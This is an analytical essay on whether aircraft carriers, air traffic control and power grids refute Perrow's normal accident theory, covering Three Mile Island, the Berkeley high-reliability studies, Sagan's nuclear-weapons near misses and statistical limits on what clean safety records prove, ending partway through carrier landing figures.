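# Aircraft Carriers, Air Traffic Control and Power Grids as Counterexamples to Normal Accident Theory

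## Normal accident theory and the Berkeley studies

Normal accident theory seeks to explain why certain hazardous technologies have serious accidents even when competent people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, and set it out in his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns two properties of systems, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex to the degree that its parts can affect one another in unplanned or hidden ways. It is tightly coupled when it has so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argues that a system high in both will sooner or later have an accident that nobody foresaw, however hard its designers and operators try to prevent one.

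A few years after the book appeared, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that seemed to be doing better than this. They worked aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers, in the US air traffic control system and at a California electric utility, and they reported operations that were dangerous, complicated and fast, yet almost free of serious failure. They called these high-reliability organizations, meaning organizations that run a hazardous technology, are required never to fail seriously, and almost always meet that requirement. Many readers have since taken the three operations as counterexamples to Perrow's theory. Whether they are depends on what Perrow said and on what the Berkeley group saw and claimed.

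### Three Mile Island

A reactor like the one at Three Mile Island has two separate water circuits. Water in the reactor circuit, under high pressure, carries heat from the core to the steam generators. There the heat boils water in the turbine circuit, and the steam drives the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer maintains the pressure in the reactor circuit, and a relief valve opens if the pressure rises too high.

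According to Lochbaum's *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (2016), the plant's Unit 2 was running at 97 per cent power at 4:00 a.m. on 28 March 1979 when one of the two condensate pumps in the turbine circuit stopped. Perrow, in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), traced the probable trigger to a faulty check valve that had let water into the condensate polisher system, which cleans the turbine circuit's water. Backup pumps should have kept the steam generators supplied, but workers had left two valves closed on the backup lines after a routine test. In this design the generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, against 15 or 30 minutes in rival designs. Pressure rose in the reactor circuit and the relief valve opened as it should, but it then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room indicator showed the valve as closed because it registered only the signal sent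 to the valve, not the valve's actual position. The utility had added that indicator after an earlier failure of the valve.

Together, the four faults misled the operators: water in the polisher, two closed valves, a stuck relief valve and a misleading indicator. An emergency system called high-pressure injection began forcing water into the reactor circuit. The operators saw pressure falling in the core and rising in the pressurizer, two readings that did not fit together, and no instrument measured the water level in the core directly. They feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can damage the plant, so they cut the injection to about half while the core was losing water.

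The confusion lasted for more than two hours. In the National Academies account, the four big pumps that push water through the reactor began to vibrate after about an hour and a quarter, because they were moving a mixture of water and steam. The operators shut down two, and half an hour later the other two. A shift supervisor who arrived two hours into the accident took 20 minutes to conclude that the relief valve was stuck open, then closed a second valve to stop the leak. Over half the core melted. In his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow wrote that operators would have easily handled any of the four failures if it had happened alone, and that three of them had happened before.

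Perrow concluded in 1981 that nobody could have prevented the accident. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators. An American Nuclear Society article attributes the accident to two omissions in the design work: nobody told the relief valve's manufacturer that the valve had to be able to close after exposure to accident conditions, and the safety analysis did not cover leaks from very small breaks. According to the article, correcting either omission would have prevented the accident.

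Some of Perrow's own evidence also supports this view. The same type of valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. In September 1977 one stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators also cut back the injection. The plant was running at about nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before the core was damaged. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had described the dangerous sequence in a report that reached the federal regulator sixteen months before the accident. Perrow answered that such papers are recognisable as warnings only in hindsight, because utilities were sending the regulator some 2,000 event reports a year and nobody could know which mattered. He added that new instructions issued after the accident told operators to keep the injection running, but this proved dangerous at another plant within months, and the instructions were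 changed back towards the old ones.

That last detail is good evidence that experts did not understand the system well even after studying its failure. The engineer's report is harder to reconcile with the idea of an accident nobody anticipated. *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations* (Bourrier, 2011) notes that Andrew Hopkins, a later critic, concluded that Three Mile Island was not a normal accident. Hopkins has a point if the definition is read strictly, but Perrow's account has held up better as a description of how trained people lose track of a plant they are running.

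### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow still treated "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" as two names for one thing. By the time of the book he had separated them, and *Accidents, Normal* gives a list of traits for each. Paraphrased, the traits that distinguish complex systems from what Perrow calls linear ones are these:

| Interactively complex | Linear |
|---|---|
| Parts stand close together | Parts stand apart |
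| One part serves several others | Each connection has a single purpose |
| Subsystems interconnect | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes are available | Substitution is easy |
| Feedback loops are common | Feedback loops are few |
| Controls have several functions and interact | Controls are separate and have one function each |
| Operators infer the state of the system from indirect readings | Operators see the state of the system directly |
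| People understand the process only in part | People understand the process well |

The list for coupling is about time and slack. It includes redundancy, meaning a second person, unit or check that can do a task or catch an error if the first fails.

| Tightly coupled | Loosely coupled |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | The process can wait |
| Steps follow a fixed order | The order of steps can change |
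| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods are available |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | Some slack is possible |
| Buffers and redundancy exist only where designers put them | Buffers and redundancy also turn up by luck |
| Substitutes are limited and planned in advance | Substitutes happen to be at hand |

Three Mile Island had features from both lists. The indicator lamp gave operators indirect information, and the steam generators left them two or three minutes to think.

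Perrow charts systems by their interactions, which can be linear or complex, and their coupling, which can be loose or tight. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, so a failure in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. Anyone can understand why it is failing, but that may not help, because the failure of one component causes others to fail. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its parts affect one another in unplanned ways, but another teacher can stand in for an absent one, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Perrow expects normal accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants.

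The MIT engineers Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute that the two properties are independent. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, they argue that tight coupling itself produces interactive complexity, because a change in one closely linked part quickly alters many others. Perrow's counterexample is the dam, though it is a rather simple machine to base an answer on. The axes of his chart also have no units, so two careful people can put the same system in different places.

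Of the Berkeley cases, Perrow's chart includes power grids and airways but not aircraft carriers. He opens the encyclopedia article by listing the air transport system, including traffic control, among complex and tightly coupled systems. He later writes that air traffic control was more tightly coupled before separation rules and narrow routes gave it some slack. He thinks most systems that began as both complex and tightly coupled have found ways to become less so, and he gives the example of the jet engine, which he describes as simpler and more linear than the piston engine it replaced.

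### Which accidents count, and what to do about them

A normal accident, which Perrow also calls a system accident, comes from several failures, often small, that interact in a way designers and operators did not anticipate. In the purest case, nobody has done anything seriously wrong. A component failure accident comes from failures linked in ways people could have foreseen, so it is preventable in principle. Perrow holds that component failure accidents are far more common. He blames them on pressure to produce, investigations that protect the investigators' interests, and arrangements that let companies pass the cost of accidents to the public.

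Perrow defines a normal accident strictly. He excludes the chemical release at Bhopal, the Chernobyl explosion, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill, because in each of them people made large and avoidable mistakes. The Berkeley group read him more loosely from the start. In a note to their first article on the carriers, *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) gave Bhopal and Chernobyl as recent examples that met his criteria.

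Perrow calls an accident "normal" because it belongs to the nature of the system, not because it is frequent. His view of how often such accidents happen changed. In 1981 he called them infrequent "but far from rare", and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. The encyclopedia article describes them as inevitable and rare.

Perrow bases his policy on the claim that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Where such an accident could kill hundreds at once or contaminate large areas, he argues that society should abandon the system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He thinks better training and more safety devices will not suffice, because safety devices add complexity of their own. He also thinks these systems need central and local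 control at the same time and can hardly have both. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, when engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen its links. This is a fair criticism of his argument about safety devices but a less fair one of his policy, which includes that sort of redesign.

### The Berkeley project

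Three academics started the Berkeley work in the mid-1980s. Todd La Porte was a political scientist who had flown attack aircraft for the Marine Corps. Gene Rochlin had trained in physics and written on the politics of plutonium, and Karlene Roberts was an organizational psychologist in the business school. Karl Weick, then at the University of Texas, soon joined them. Paul Schulman of Mills College also joined, and Paula Consolini wrote with La Porte. According to Bourrier, they began close to Perrow's position, with everything in the literature suggesting that organizations working under such conditions would eventually fail. Then they noticed some that were doing far better than expected.

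The Berkeley group began with three cases: the US Federal Aviation Administration's air traffic control system, the electric operations and power generation side of the California utility Pacific Gas and Electric, and peacetime flight operations in a Navy carrier group with two nuclear-powered carriers, USS Enterprise and USS Carl Vinson. Bourrier says the researchers later added the utility's nuclear plant at Diablo Canyon. Two of the founders remember this differently. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, puts Diablo Canyon among the original three and leaves out the grid, and Rochlin's retrospective, *How to Hunt a Very Reliable Organization* (2011), also lists nuclear plant operations as one of the three core cases. But the 1987 article, written while the work was going on, names "utility grid management", so the grid belongs to the first set.

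The researchers chose these organizations because they already looked reliable. According to Bourrier, the group decided at the outset that the organizations had the right properties, and never meant to test a large sample to see which ones qualified. The abstract of their National Science Foundation grant, which Grantome reproduces, likewise describes three organizations whose performance often surpasses expectations. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still selects "on the dependent variable", meaning it picks cases by the outcome it wants to explain. Such a study can show that very reliable operations exist, but without failed organizations for comparison, it cannot show which of their habits made them reliable.

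Roberts points out another limit, that the group studied parts of organizations rather than whole ones. Flight operations are only some of what a carrier does, and a carrier is only part of a fleet. She mentions the explosion of a Pacific Gas and Electric gas pipeline at San Bruno, California, as an example of an organization failing to operate reliably. A good record in one department of the utility evidently did not extend to the whole company.

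The project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the Carl Vinson, where managers from all three organizations found they faced much the same problems. Over three years, three senior researchers then went to sea on the two carriers for five to ten days at a time. One might work the flight deck while another watched the bridge and the third learned from the tower how the crew launched and recovered aircraft. They typed up field notes every few hours when the ship's pace allowed. They followed the ships under four captains, through training off California and across the Pacific into the South China Sea. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little use early on, because researchers need to know roughly what is going on before they can use them. The group published much less about how it worked on shore.

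Perrow later accused the Berkeley group of being too close to the people it studied to judge them objectively. The 1987 article lends his charge some support. It appeared in the *Naval War College Review*, thanked the Navy as a "gracious host", and warned of the risks of cutting funding for time at sea. This doesn't make the observations wrong, and no document could have shown how a flight deck runs from hour to hour. But because the researchers were the Navy's guests, the accident figures have to come from another source.

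### What the group claimed

Rochlin and colleagues first claimed that a small number of American organizations perform complex and hazardous tasks every day in which they must not fail, and that their "devotion to a zero rate of error is almost matched by performance". The carriers puzzled them most, because air traffic control and the utilities rely on long training, careful selection and stable teams, whereas the Navy gets its results with a young crew, and half of its officers leave each year. The researchers credited overlapping checks, authority that shifts with the task, and constant training, and presented their findings under the heading "preliminary conclusions". Rochlin later wrote that the group was not there to make things work better.

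The group also did not claim to have refuted Perrow. In 1987 Rochlin and colleagues granted that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in both experience and theory, but pointed to a few organizations that appeared to succeed anyway. La Porte and Consolini's 1991 article, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, has the words "theoretical challenges" in its subtitle, a weaker claim than refutation, since a theory can survive many exceptions.

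Researchers never settled how reliable an organization must be to count as a high-reliability organization. In 1990 Roberts proposed that an organization qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically on the order of tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous business still in operation would pass this test, since one can imagine a failure at every second of the day. They propose measuring the accident rate for a given activity over a given time instead. They are right about the measure, because counting imagined failures gives no way to compare a carrier with an airport.

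In 1993 Rochlin instead defined high-reliability organizations mainly by the demands on them. His list, which Roberts reprints, describes these demands without requiring a particular accident rate. The organization must stay safe to keep operating, and it must also deliver a high level of service. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It avoids learning its main task by trial and error, for fear that the first error would leave no chance to try again. It has to manage a complex technology in real time, and outsiders notice and criticize any lapse almost at once.

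This was also why Rochlin disliked the label. He called it "both necessary and unfortunate" because "high reliability" suggests that the group had measured these organizations against a fixed standard and found that they met it. The group had instead judged how they handled a demanding technology from day to day. He thought "reliability-seeking" would have been a better term, but the original label stuck. PSNet's *High Reliability* (2019), a primer for American hospitals, defines these organizations as ones that work in complex, high-hazard fields for long periods without serious accidents, which turns a description of what society demands into a claim about what the organization has achieved.

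The political scientist Scott Sagan made the Berkeley work into a rival to Perrow's theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He called Perrow's theory pessimistic and the Berkeley group's optimistic, and found that Perrow's fitted his cases better. Bourrier credits Sagan with launching the debate but doubts that he invented the quarrel, since the group had already argued with Perrow in its early papers. In 1994 La Porte protested that his group's research followed on from Perrow's and did not compete with it, but Perrow disagreed. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) still used the same division, listing Sagan with Perrow on one side and La Porte, Roberts, Rochlin and Weick on the other.

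## What a counterexample would have to show

The case against Perrow from aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids has four premises:

1. The three operations are interactively complex and tightly coupled.
2. They very rarely fail in a serious way.
3. Their practices, such as overlapping checks and constant training, are the reason.
4. Other organizations could adopt those practices with similar results.

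To refute the claim that every complex and tightly coupled system will have normal accidents, a critic needs to show only that one such system has run safely for long enough, even if nobody can say why. But Perrow also claims that trying harder will not prevent these accidents. To refute that as well, a critic must show that the organization's practices prevented accidents, since it could have been safe by luck.

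A hospital manager looking for lessons wants to know whether the practices work and whether they would work in a hospital. A carrier's place on Perrow's chart matters little to the manager unless the manager's own system is complex and tightly coupled. Dulac and colleagues think the Berkeley cases offer such a manager little help, because they consider all the cases relatively simple and loosely coupled.

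### Inevitable and frequent

Normal accidents can be both inevitable and rare, as Perrow came to describe them. *Accidents, Normal* explains that they are rare because several failures have to combine in just the right way. Suppose a system has a constant one in 1,000 chance of a normal accident each year. Over 50 years the chance of at least one accident is about 5 per cent, so most people who spent a career in that system would never see one. Over 1,000 years the chance is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty.

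But the same arithmetic applies to any system with a constant risk, including a dam or an assembly line, so inevitability alone cannot separate Perrow's dangerous systems from the rest. For his theory to have content, Perrow must also claim that normal accidents happen more often where complexity and coupling are both high, and that good management cannot bring the rate down to that of simpler systems.

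Researchers could test a claim like that, most easily if it included a number, as Perrow's 1981 forecast for nuclear plants did. He expected sixteen accidents or near accidents in five years. If that forecast was right and the events were independent, the chance of seeing none would have been about one in nine million, so five years without any would have been strong evidence against it. The same five years would not be strong evidence against his later position, that the accidents will happen but rarely.

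### Perrow's footnote

A safe system is a counterexample only if it is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow recognized that his judgments of these properties might be circular. In a footnote to his chart, which Leveson, Dulac and colleagues quote at length in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, he admitted that he may have inferred the properties of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If air traffic control causes few accidents, for example, one may decide that it "must" be neither very complex nor tightly coupled, and then look for evidence of that. He saw "no way to avoid this possible circularity", because he had built the scheme by examining the same systems. He thought others would have to test it on new systems, with more rigorous concepts.

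The admission is serious because air traffic control is one of the three supposed counterexamples. If a good safety record is a reason to move a system out of the chart's quadrant for complex, tightly coupled systems, then no good record can count against the theory.

Leveson and colleagues would avoid the circularity by rating each design directly instead of giving a whole industry one place on Perrow's chart. For example, Perrow classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but Leveson and colleagues say spacecraft designers use very conservative, loosely coupled designs. They also object that the Berkeley researchers called the systems they studied tightly coupled without defining the term carefully. They argue that most of those systems are neither tightly coupled nor interactively complex by engineering definitions.

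Dulac and colleagues add that the Berkeley group's own description rules out interactive complexity. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is hard to reconcile with hidden interactions. This objection goes a little too far, because La Porte and Consolini describe nearly full knowledge and say in the same passage that people fear they might wrongly believe they had prepared for everything. A crew can understand every machine on a ship and still not foresee how several of them will interact in bad weather.

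Leveson and colleagues also cite accident rates against the chart, but these are weaker evidence. They note that aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the dangerous corner but have few accidents, while manufacturing is in the safest corner even though many oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. But Perrow lists chemical plants separately, among his complex and tightly coupled systems. They also point to mining, which is low on the chart and historically very dangerous. Perrow never said that linear systems were safe, only that their accidents are usually component failure accidents, so a large number of deaths in a mine need not contradict his theory.

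A fair test would count normal accidents separately from component failure accidents. One team would rate designs for complexity and coupling without knowing their safety records, and another would sort accidents into the two types without knowing the ratings. If the designs rated high on both had no more normal accidents per year of operation than the others, that would be strong evidence against the theory. The sorting would be difficult because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, Perrow's definition distinguishes the two types only by whether somebody could have anticipated the sequence of events, and after most accidents an investigator can find a person who did.

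Hopkins, in *Issues in safety science*, concludes that normal accident theory fails to explain any real accident. That is a harsher conclusion than the evidence from Three Mile Island requires. But if he is right, the theory has no accident to confirm it, and no record of safe operation could refute it either.

### What a clean record can prove

Even for a system that clearly is complex and tightly coupled, a record without failures only sets an upper limit on how often it fails. Let p be the chance of failure in one trial, such as one flight, and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, the chance of no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event, so it solves

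(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the natural logarithm of (1 − p) is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So np is about 3, and the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

The rule also works for years. La Porte and Consolini reported that US air traffic control had gone five years without a collision of the kind they counted. Three divided by five is 0.6, so the true rate could have been as high as 0.6 collisions a year, or one every twenty months. It may have been close to zero, but five years are too few to tell. Showing with the same confidence that such collisions happen less than once in 50 years would take 150 years without one.

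Counting flights instead of years does not lower the yearly bound. At a round figure of 10 million flights a year, five years give 50 million trials and a bound of 6 in 100 million per flight. That looks far more impressive, but over 10 million flights a year it is still 0.6 a year.

The calculation also assumes that trials are independent, but flights share software, rules, training and habits. A million flights that rely on the same program are closer to one test for a hidden fault in it than to a million. In the extreme case, where safety over the whole five years depended on one shared condition, the record would contain a single success, which is compatible with a failure chance of up to 95 per cent. Real systems fall between this extreme and full independence, so the true bound is looser than 3/n, but nobody can work out how much looser from the record alone. A clean record is also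 weak evidence about conditions that never came up, such as war in the case of the carriers that the Berkeley group watched in peacetime.

A narrow definition of failure makes a record look better without making anyone safer. If analysts count only collisions between two aircraft under controllers' direction, the bound does not cover near misses, accidents on the ground, or collisions with aircraft that controllers are not directing.

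*Accidents, Normal* gives an example from the chemical industry. After the Bhopal disaster and a similar leak in West Virginia, the US government calculated that the country had had 17 releases with Bhopal's catastrophic potential in 20 years. None became a disaster on that scale because the other necessary conditions were missing. The industry therefore had 20 years without such a disaster, which puts an upper bound of 0.15 a year on the rate, but it had almost one release a year that could have led to one. Luck can account for much of the difference. When a chemical plant at Flixborough in England exploded in 1974, it devastated the plant and part of the nearby town, but it was a Saturday, so few workers were in, and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

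### Choosing the successes

The same arithmetic applies to Roberts's 1990 test, which requires tens of thousands of chances to fail catastrophically and no such failure. For 30,000 chances, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one catastrophe in 10,000 chances, so an organization that meets 30,000 such chances every year could still expect as many as three catastrophes a year.

Dulac and colleagues objected that one can imagine a failure at every second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with one fatal accident a day would still have 86,399 seconds each day in which it could have failed and did not. It would pass Roberts's test within a day, which she plainly did not intend. A landing or a handover between controllers would be a more sensible unit, but her definition does not specify one, and the result depends on the unit.

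Hopkins describes a similar difficulty. He finds it impossible to identify real high-reliability organizations on which anyone could test or refine the theory. A category with no certain members is as useless for research as a test that nearly everyone passes. Dulac and colleagues would use accident rates instead, and by their account carrier landings have a higher rate than many other high-risk activities.

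The Berkeley group picked organizations with good safety records, which creates a separate problem. Imagine 1,000 organizations that each have a 5 per cent chance of disaster every year, whatever their managers do. After 50 years, about 77 of them would have clean records. A researcher who visited three of the 77 would probably find careful training, overlapping checks and dedicated people, and might conclude that these had kept the organizations safe, even though in this example they made no difference. The researcher would have to visit some of the other 923 to discover that.

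The three operations can still be counterexamples even though researchers chose them for their safety records, because one genuine exception refutes a universal claim however it was found. But choosing them this way undermines the 3/n bound, which holds only if the researcher chose the system before looking at its record.

Perrow noticed the reverse of this mistake in accident investigations. He wrote that investigators find conditions A and B at a failed plant and blame them for the accident, but nobody examines the plants that had A and B and no accident. The criticism also applies to much of his own evidence, since *Normal Accidents* is largely a review of accidents.

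### Sagan's test

*The Limits of Safety* was a more demanding test, because Sagan applied both theories to the same events. He chose American nuclear weapons as a hard case for Perrow, since high-reliability ideas should have worked there if they worked anywhere. There had never been an accidental nuclear war or an accidental nuclear detonation. The country's leaders gave preventing such accidents the highest priority, and the armed forces could isolate, train and discipline their people more strictly than any power company can.

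Sagan used formerly classified archives and found a history of close calls, several of them from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 25 October a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear climbing the fence, which he took for an intruder. The wrong alarm went off at an air base in Wisconsin, signalling that war might have begun, and pilots ran to their aircraft before an official drove onto the runway and stopped them. Three days later a radar post picked up a satellite near Cuba just as somebody loaded a test tape that simulated a Soviet attack. Its staff reported the attack as real and understood the mistake only when no explosion followed. The satellite or the tape alone would have been harmless, which is very close to the pattern Perrow describes.

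Sagan also examined the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed bomber near Thule in Greenland. He concluded that the high-reliability account was inadequate. In Perrow's summary of the book, training was ineffective, organizations often failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety.

Leveson and colleagues reply that the same near misses can be read as proof of how lucky the country was or of how well defended the weapons were. Counting near misses can't settle which reading is right, because the count shows how often a dangerous sequence begins but not how likely it was to end in disaster. If ten independent near misses all ended harmlessly, the chance of disaster in each could have been anywhere from almost nothing to 26 per cent. Leveson and colleagues also cite more than 60 years without an accidental detonation, but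 this doesn't settle the question either, since by the 3/n rule 60 such years are compatible with an average of one detonation every 20 years.

Asking what stopped each sequence is more useful. Sagan gives most of the credit to individual common sense, people outside the organization and luck. During the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters went up to intercept it but held their fire. No American safeguard accounts for their restraint. The case of the bear is more arguable, because an official who notices a mistake and stops a take-off in time is the sort of person the Berkeley group admired.

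Sagan also altered the theory he favoured. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he gave more weight to the limits on what people can know and decide under uncertainty, and to the interests of groups inside an organization. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that additions of this kind replace the theory instead of expanding it. He has a point, because if poor training and rivalry between units cause accidents, complexity and coupling are only part of the explanation. A better-run organization could then prevent some of those accidents, which is close to what the Berkeley group believed.

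### The exchanges of 1994 and 2009

In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published comments on Sagan's book from both sides. La Porte titled his *A Strawman Speaks Up*, and he and Rochlin wrote a rejoinder to Perrow. La Porte protested that the theories did not compete. If he was right, the three operations are not counterexamples, which is a problem for anyone who uses his work against Perrow.

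La Porte's position is defensible, because Perrow asked whether certain systems will eventually fail, while the Berkeley group asked how people keep such systems from failing today. One accident in fifty years would fit both accounts. The two accounts conflict more over policy. A government convinced by Perrow would give up its most dangerous systems, whereas one convinced by the Berkeley group might keep them and spend more on training. Still, according to Bourrier, Perrow acknowledged that both theories had offered an alternative to how engineers and economists think about risk.

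His charge that the fieldworkers had come too close to their hosts bears mainly on their explanations of why the organizations were safe. Researchers who live with a crew and admire it may credit the crew's habits with results that came from slack in the schedule or from luck. They are less likely to be wrong about whether a ship had an accident. Bourrier adds that the two sides worked from different materials. Perrow and Sagan relied on documents, often written after something had gone wrong, while the Berkeley group combined documents with interviews and observation. Both methods can mislead, because accident files cover few ordinary days and a researcher who spends ten days at sea will probably see only ordinary ones. By the 3/n rule, ten days without a catastrophe rule out only rates above about three in ten days.

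Rijpma (1997), in *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, tried to break the deadlock by examining how complexity and coupling affect the strategies organizations use to become reliable, and how those strategies in turn affect complexity and coupling. Rijpma found that the theories conflict in some places and reach similar conclusions in others, and thought each could borrow from the other. Rijpma's 2003 essay on the same debate had a more pessimistic title, *From Deadlock to Dead End*.

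Shrivastava and colleagues tried again to reconcile the two theories in 2009. They argued that the theories seem to disagree because they deal with accidents at different points in time, and that neither, as it stood, could be proved false. Perrow saw little value in this reconciliation. He granted that the misuse of bureaucratic power could explain some accidents, and was content for his theory to stand beside others. But he insisted that complexity and coupling do not depend on the time of operation, and that normal accidents are inevitable whether or not an organization follows high-reliability practices.

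Perrow's point about time is doubtful, since a controller has more slack at three in the morning than at the evening peak. His point about practices is more helpful, because it narrows the evidence that could count against him. He agrees that organizations can prevent component failure accidents, so a carrier that avoids them through good training doesn't contradict his theory. A critic would need a system with hidden interactions and very little slack that has run without a normal accident long enough to make luck an implausible explanation.

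## How a carrier flight deck works and how often it fails

Of the three operations, the carrier flight deck seems to be the best counterexample to Perrow's theory. Rochlin and colleagues thought it worked under the most extreme conditions and in the least stable setting of the three. A senior officer asked them to imagine San Francisco airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Aircraft land and take off at the same time, refuel with their engines running and share the ground with live bombs. Many of the people handling the aircraft are about 20 years old and new to the work.

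### One cycle of launch and recovery

In the 1980s a large American carrier went to sea with 80 to 90 aircraft. The hangar could not hold them all, so many stayed parked on the flight deck. Carriers work in cycles, launching one group of aircraft and then recovering the group launched in the previous cycle. Launching first frees deck space that the returning aircraft will need.

To launch an aircraft, the deck crew guides it onto a catapult and hooks its nose wheel to a shuttle that runs along a slot in the deck. They check the aircraft's weight with the pilot, because the force of the catapult has to match it. The pilot goes to full power, and within two or three seconds the catapult throws the aircraft off the deck at around 150 miles an hour.

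Returning aircraft circle near the ship at assigned heights and come down one at a time, about a minute apart. Four steel cables, called arresting wires, lie across the landing strip, and the pilot tries to catch one with a hook under the tail. Each wire runs below the deck to its own arresting-gear engine, a large hydraulic brake. The U.S. Navy says the gear on the carrier Harry S. Truman stops an aircraft moving at about 170 miles an hour on a strip about 330 feet long.

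The brakes need a new setting whenever a different type of aircraft approaches. Somebody identifies the aircraft, the tower gives the setting for its weight, and four separate teams set the brakes' four engines by hand while up to a dozen people around the ship listen for mistakes. According to Rochlin and colleagues, a setting that is too heavy can pull the hook out of the aircraft's tail, and one that is too light can let the aircraft roll slowly off the end of the deck into the sea.

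Meanwhile the deck crew has to unhook the previous aircraft, move it out of the way and pull the wire back into place. Until they have done this and everyone is behind the safety line, the deck is "foul" and nobody may land. The landing signal officer, an experienced pilot who stands beside the strip near the stern, watches the approach and corrects the incoming pilot by radio. If the approach is poor or the deck is still foul, the officer orders a wave-off, and the incoming pilot must add power and go round again.

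On touchdown the pilot pushes the throttle fully forward, because the hook may miss all four wires and the aircraft then needs enough speed to fly off the far end. Pilots call such a miss a bolter. The landing strip is angled away from the bow, so an aircraft that bolters should pass clear of those parked ahead.

### Is the flight deck complex and tightly coupled?

Perrow never placed carriers on his chart, so anyone who uses them as a counterexample to his theory has to classify them first. The classification depends on whether one considers a single landing or the whole deck.

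A single landing is close to what Perrow calls linear. Its steps follow a fixed order, and people can see most of what is happening and understand the machinery well. Dulac and colleagues describe carrier launches and landings as similar to air traffic control but much simpler. They attribute the danger to the difficulty of the pilot's task rather than to gaps in technical knowledge.

The deck as a whole is harder to understand. Fuel, weapons, running engines and people are close together, and the crew uses the same space for parking, arming, refuelling and moving aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any one person in the Navy knew all the tasks involved. Their example was ZOG, a computer system on the USS Carl Vinson that could have worked as intended only if somebody had entered almost everything there was to know about running the ship. In hindsight, they thought this was nearly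 impossible.

One of the researchers also tried parking aircraft on the scale model that the crew uses to plan the deck, and jammed it so badly that on a real deck the crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard to free it. Each parking decision was simple, but together they blocked everything, a small example of interactive complexity.

The two groups also disagree about how much carriers change. Dulac and colleagues call the environment quite stable, with only a few major innovations in nearly 75 years, such as jet aircraft and the angled deck. Rochlin and colleagues list the same innovations as evidence of how much crews had to relearn at sea without a manual. Crews had years to absorb each innovation, which favours Dulac and colleagues, but even two carriers of the same class differ in equipment and habits.

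Tight coupling is easier to see. Aircraft land about a minute apart, so a broken wire or a stalled aircraft on the landing strip soon delays everyone behind it, and they cannot wait long because they are burning fuel. A safe state is a condition to which an operation can retreat at once without creating a new danger. Launches have one, because the crew can stop and leave the aircraft on deck, but landings do not, because every aircraft in the air has to come down somewhere.

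The crowded deck makes operations more tightly coupled. Rochlin and colleagues noted that carrying fewer aircraft and spare parts would remove many of the dangers of moving aircraft. But a carrier exists to bring as much air power as possible, so the Navy deliberately accepts less room than a civilian operator would.

Leveson and colleagues counter that aircraft can be delayed or diverted in many ways, particularly in peacetime. A pilot can go round again, usually through empty airspace, refuel from a tanker aircraft or fly to an airfield on land. Dulac and colleagues add that in bad weather a peacetime carrier can postpone or cancel flying without serious consequences. They conclude that when a system with this much slack runs safely, it supports Perrow's theory.

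An accident in the Arabian Sea in August 2019 shows that a carrier's flight deck is crowded but leaves some margin for error. AVweb's *Bolter Accident Damages Five Carrier Aircraft* reports that an E-2D radar aircraft missed the arresting wires on the USS Abraham Lincoln and struck two parked fighters. The accident damaged five aircraft, but the E-2D stayed in the air and landed safely elsewhere.

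The slack a carrier has therefore varies. Near a friendly coast in good weather, recovery is fairly loosely coupled. Far out at sea, with no airfield in range and several aircraft low on fuel, it is tightly coupled, even in peacetime. The Berkeley researchers followed their ships across the Pacific, so they probably saw some of both conditions, but they did not report a separate record for each.

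### What the Berkeley figures count

The best-known figure comes from the USS Enterprise, which made its 250,000th arrested landing in April 1987, while the researchers were aboard. Those landings had required about a million individual brake settings, with no recorded case of a wrong setting causing the loss of an aircraft.

This is impressive, but it covers only one cause of loss and leaves out aircraft that crashed because of pilot error, engine failure, fire or a broken wire. It also does not show how often the checks caught a mistake, because a setting error corrected in time is not reportable and nobody writes it down. By the 3/n rule, 250,000 landings without a loss from that one cause are compatible with a rate of up to one in 83,000 landings, or one lost aircraft in about nine deployments of 9,000 landings each.

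Experienced chiefs and flight deck officers also gave the researchers an estimate for the whole fleet: six or seven serious setting errors on all American carriers in twenty years. The researchers used this estimate to calculate a rate of about one in a million, and compared it with the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

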